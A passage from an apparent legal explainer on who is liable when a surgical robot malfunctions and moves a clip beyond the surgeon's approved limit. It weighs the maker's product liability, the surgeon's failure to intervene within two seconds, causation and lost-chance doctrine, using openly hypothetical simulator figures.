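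**The software departed from the plan.** This time the image shows the clip on the cystic duct, and the surgeon limited the robot to within 3 millimetres of that position. The robot moved 9 millimetres and closed the clip too quickly for anyone to react. The surgeon's approval was sound, and the record used to identify them also supports their defence.

The patient's best claim is against the maker. In the EU, a court might presume a defect because the malfunction was obvious. In the United States, the patient would probably need an engineer to explain the fault and show that it caused the injury, which the patient in the Bryn Mawr case could not do. But the maker may not be the only party at fault. If hospital staff fitted a bent clip applier or skipped a calibration, the software could have sent the right command to an instrument that was in the wrong place.

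**The surgeon had two seconds to intervene.** The approved plan was again correct, and the robot at first followed it. Then the clip applier turned towards the main duct, and its jaws closed two seconds later. The maker faces much the same claim as before, but the patient can now also argue that the surgeon should have pressed the stop button.

Suppose 100 competent surgeons faced this failure in a simulator without warning, and only 20 stopped the robot in time. These figures are invented, but a result like this would make it hard to call the attending surgeon negligent for also failing to stop it in time.

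If the attending was talking to the anaesthetist instead of watching, that was careless, but it may not have caused the injury. In a civil case, the patient usually has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the injury. An attentive surgeon would have prevented it only one time in five, so the patient would probably lose this part of the claim, although some courts compensate patients for a lost chance. If 80 of the 100 surgeons had stopped the robot, the same inattention could make the attending liable.

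The simulator result would also count against the maker if the maker had relied mainly on the surgeon to prevent such a turn, since that protection fails four times out of five. The maker could have made the robot pause whenever it approached a different tube. If the hospital had seen the same result in its own training sessions and kept using the robot without changing anything, it would have to explain why.
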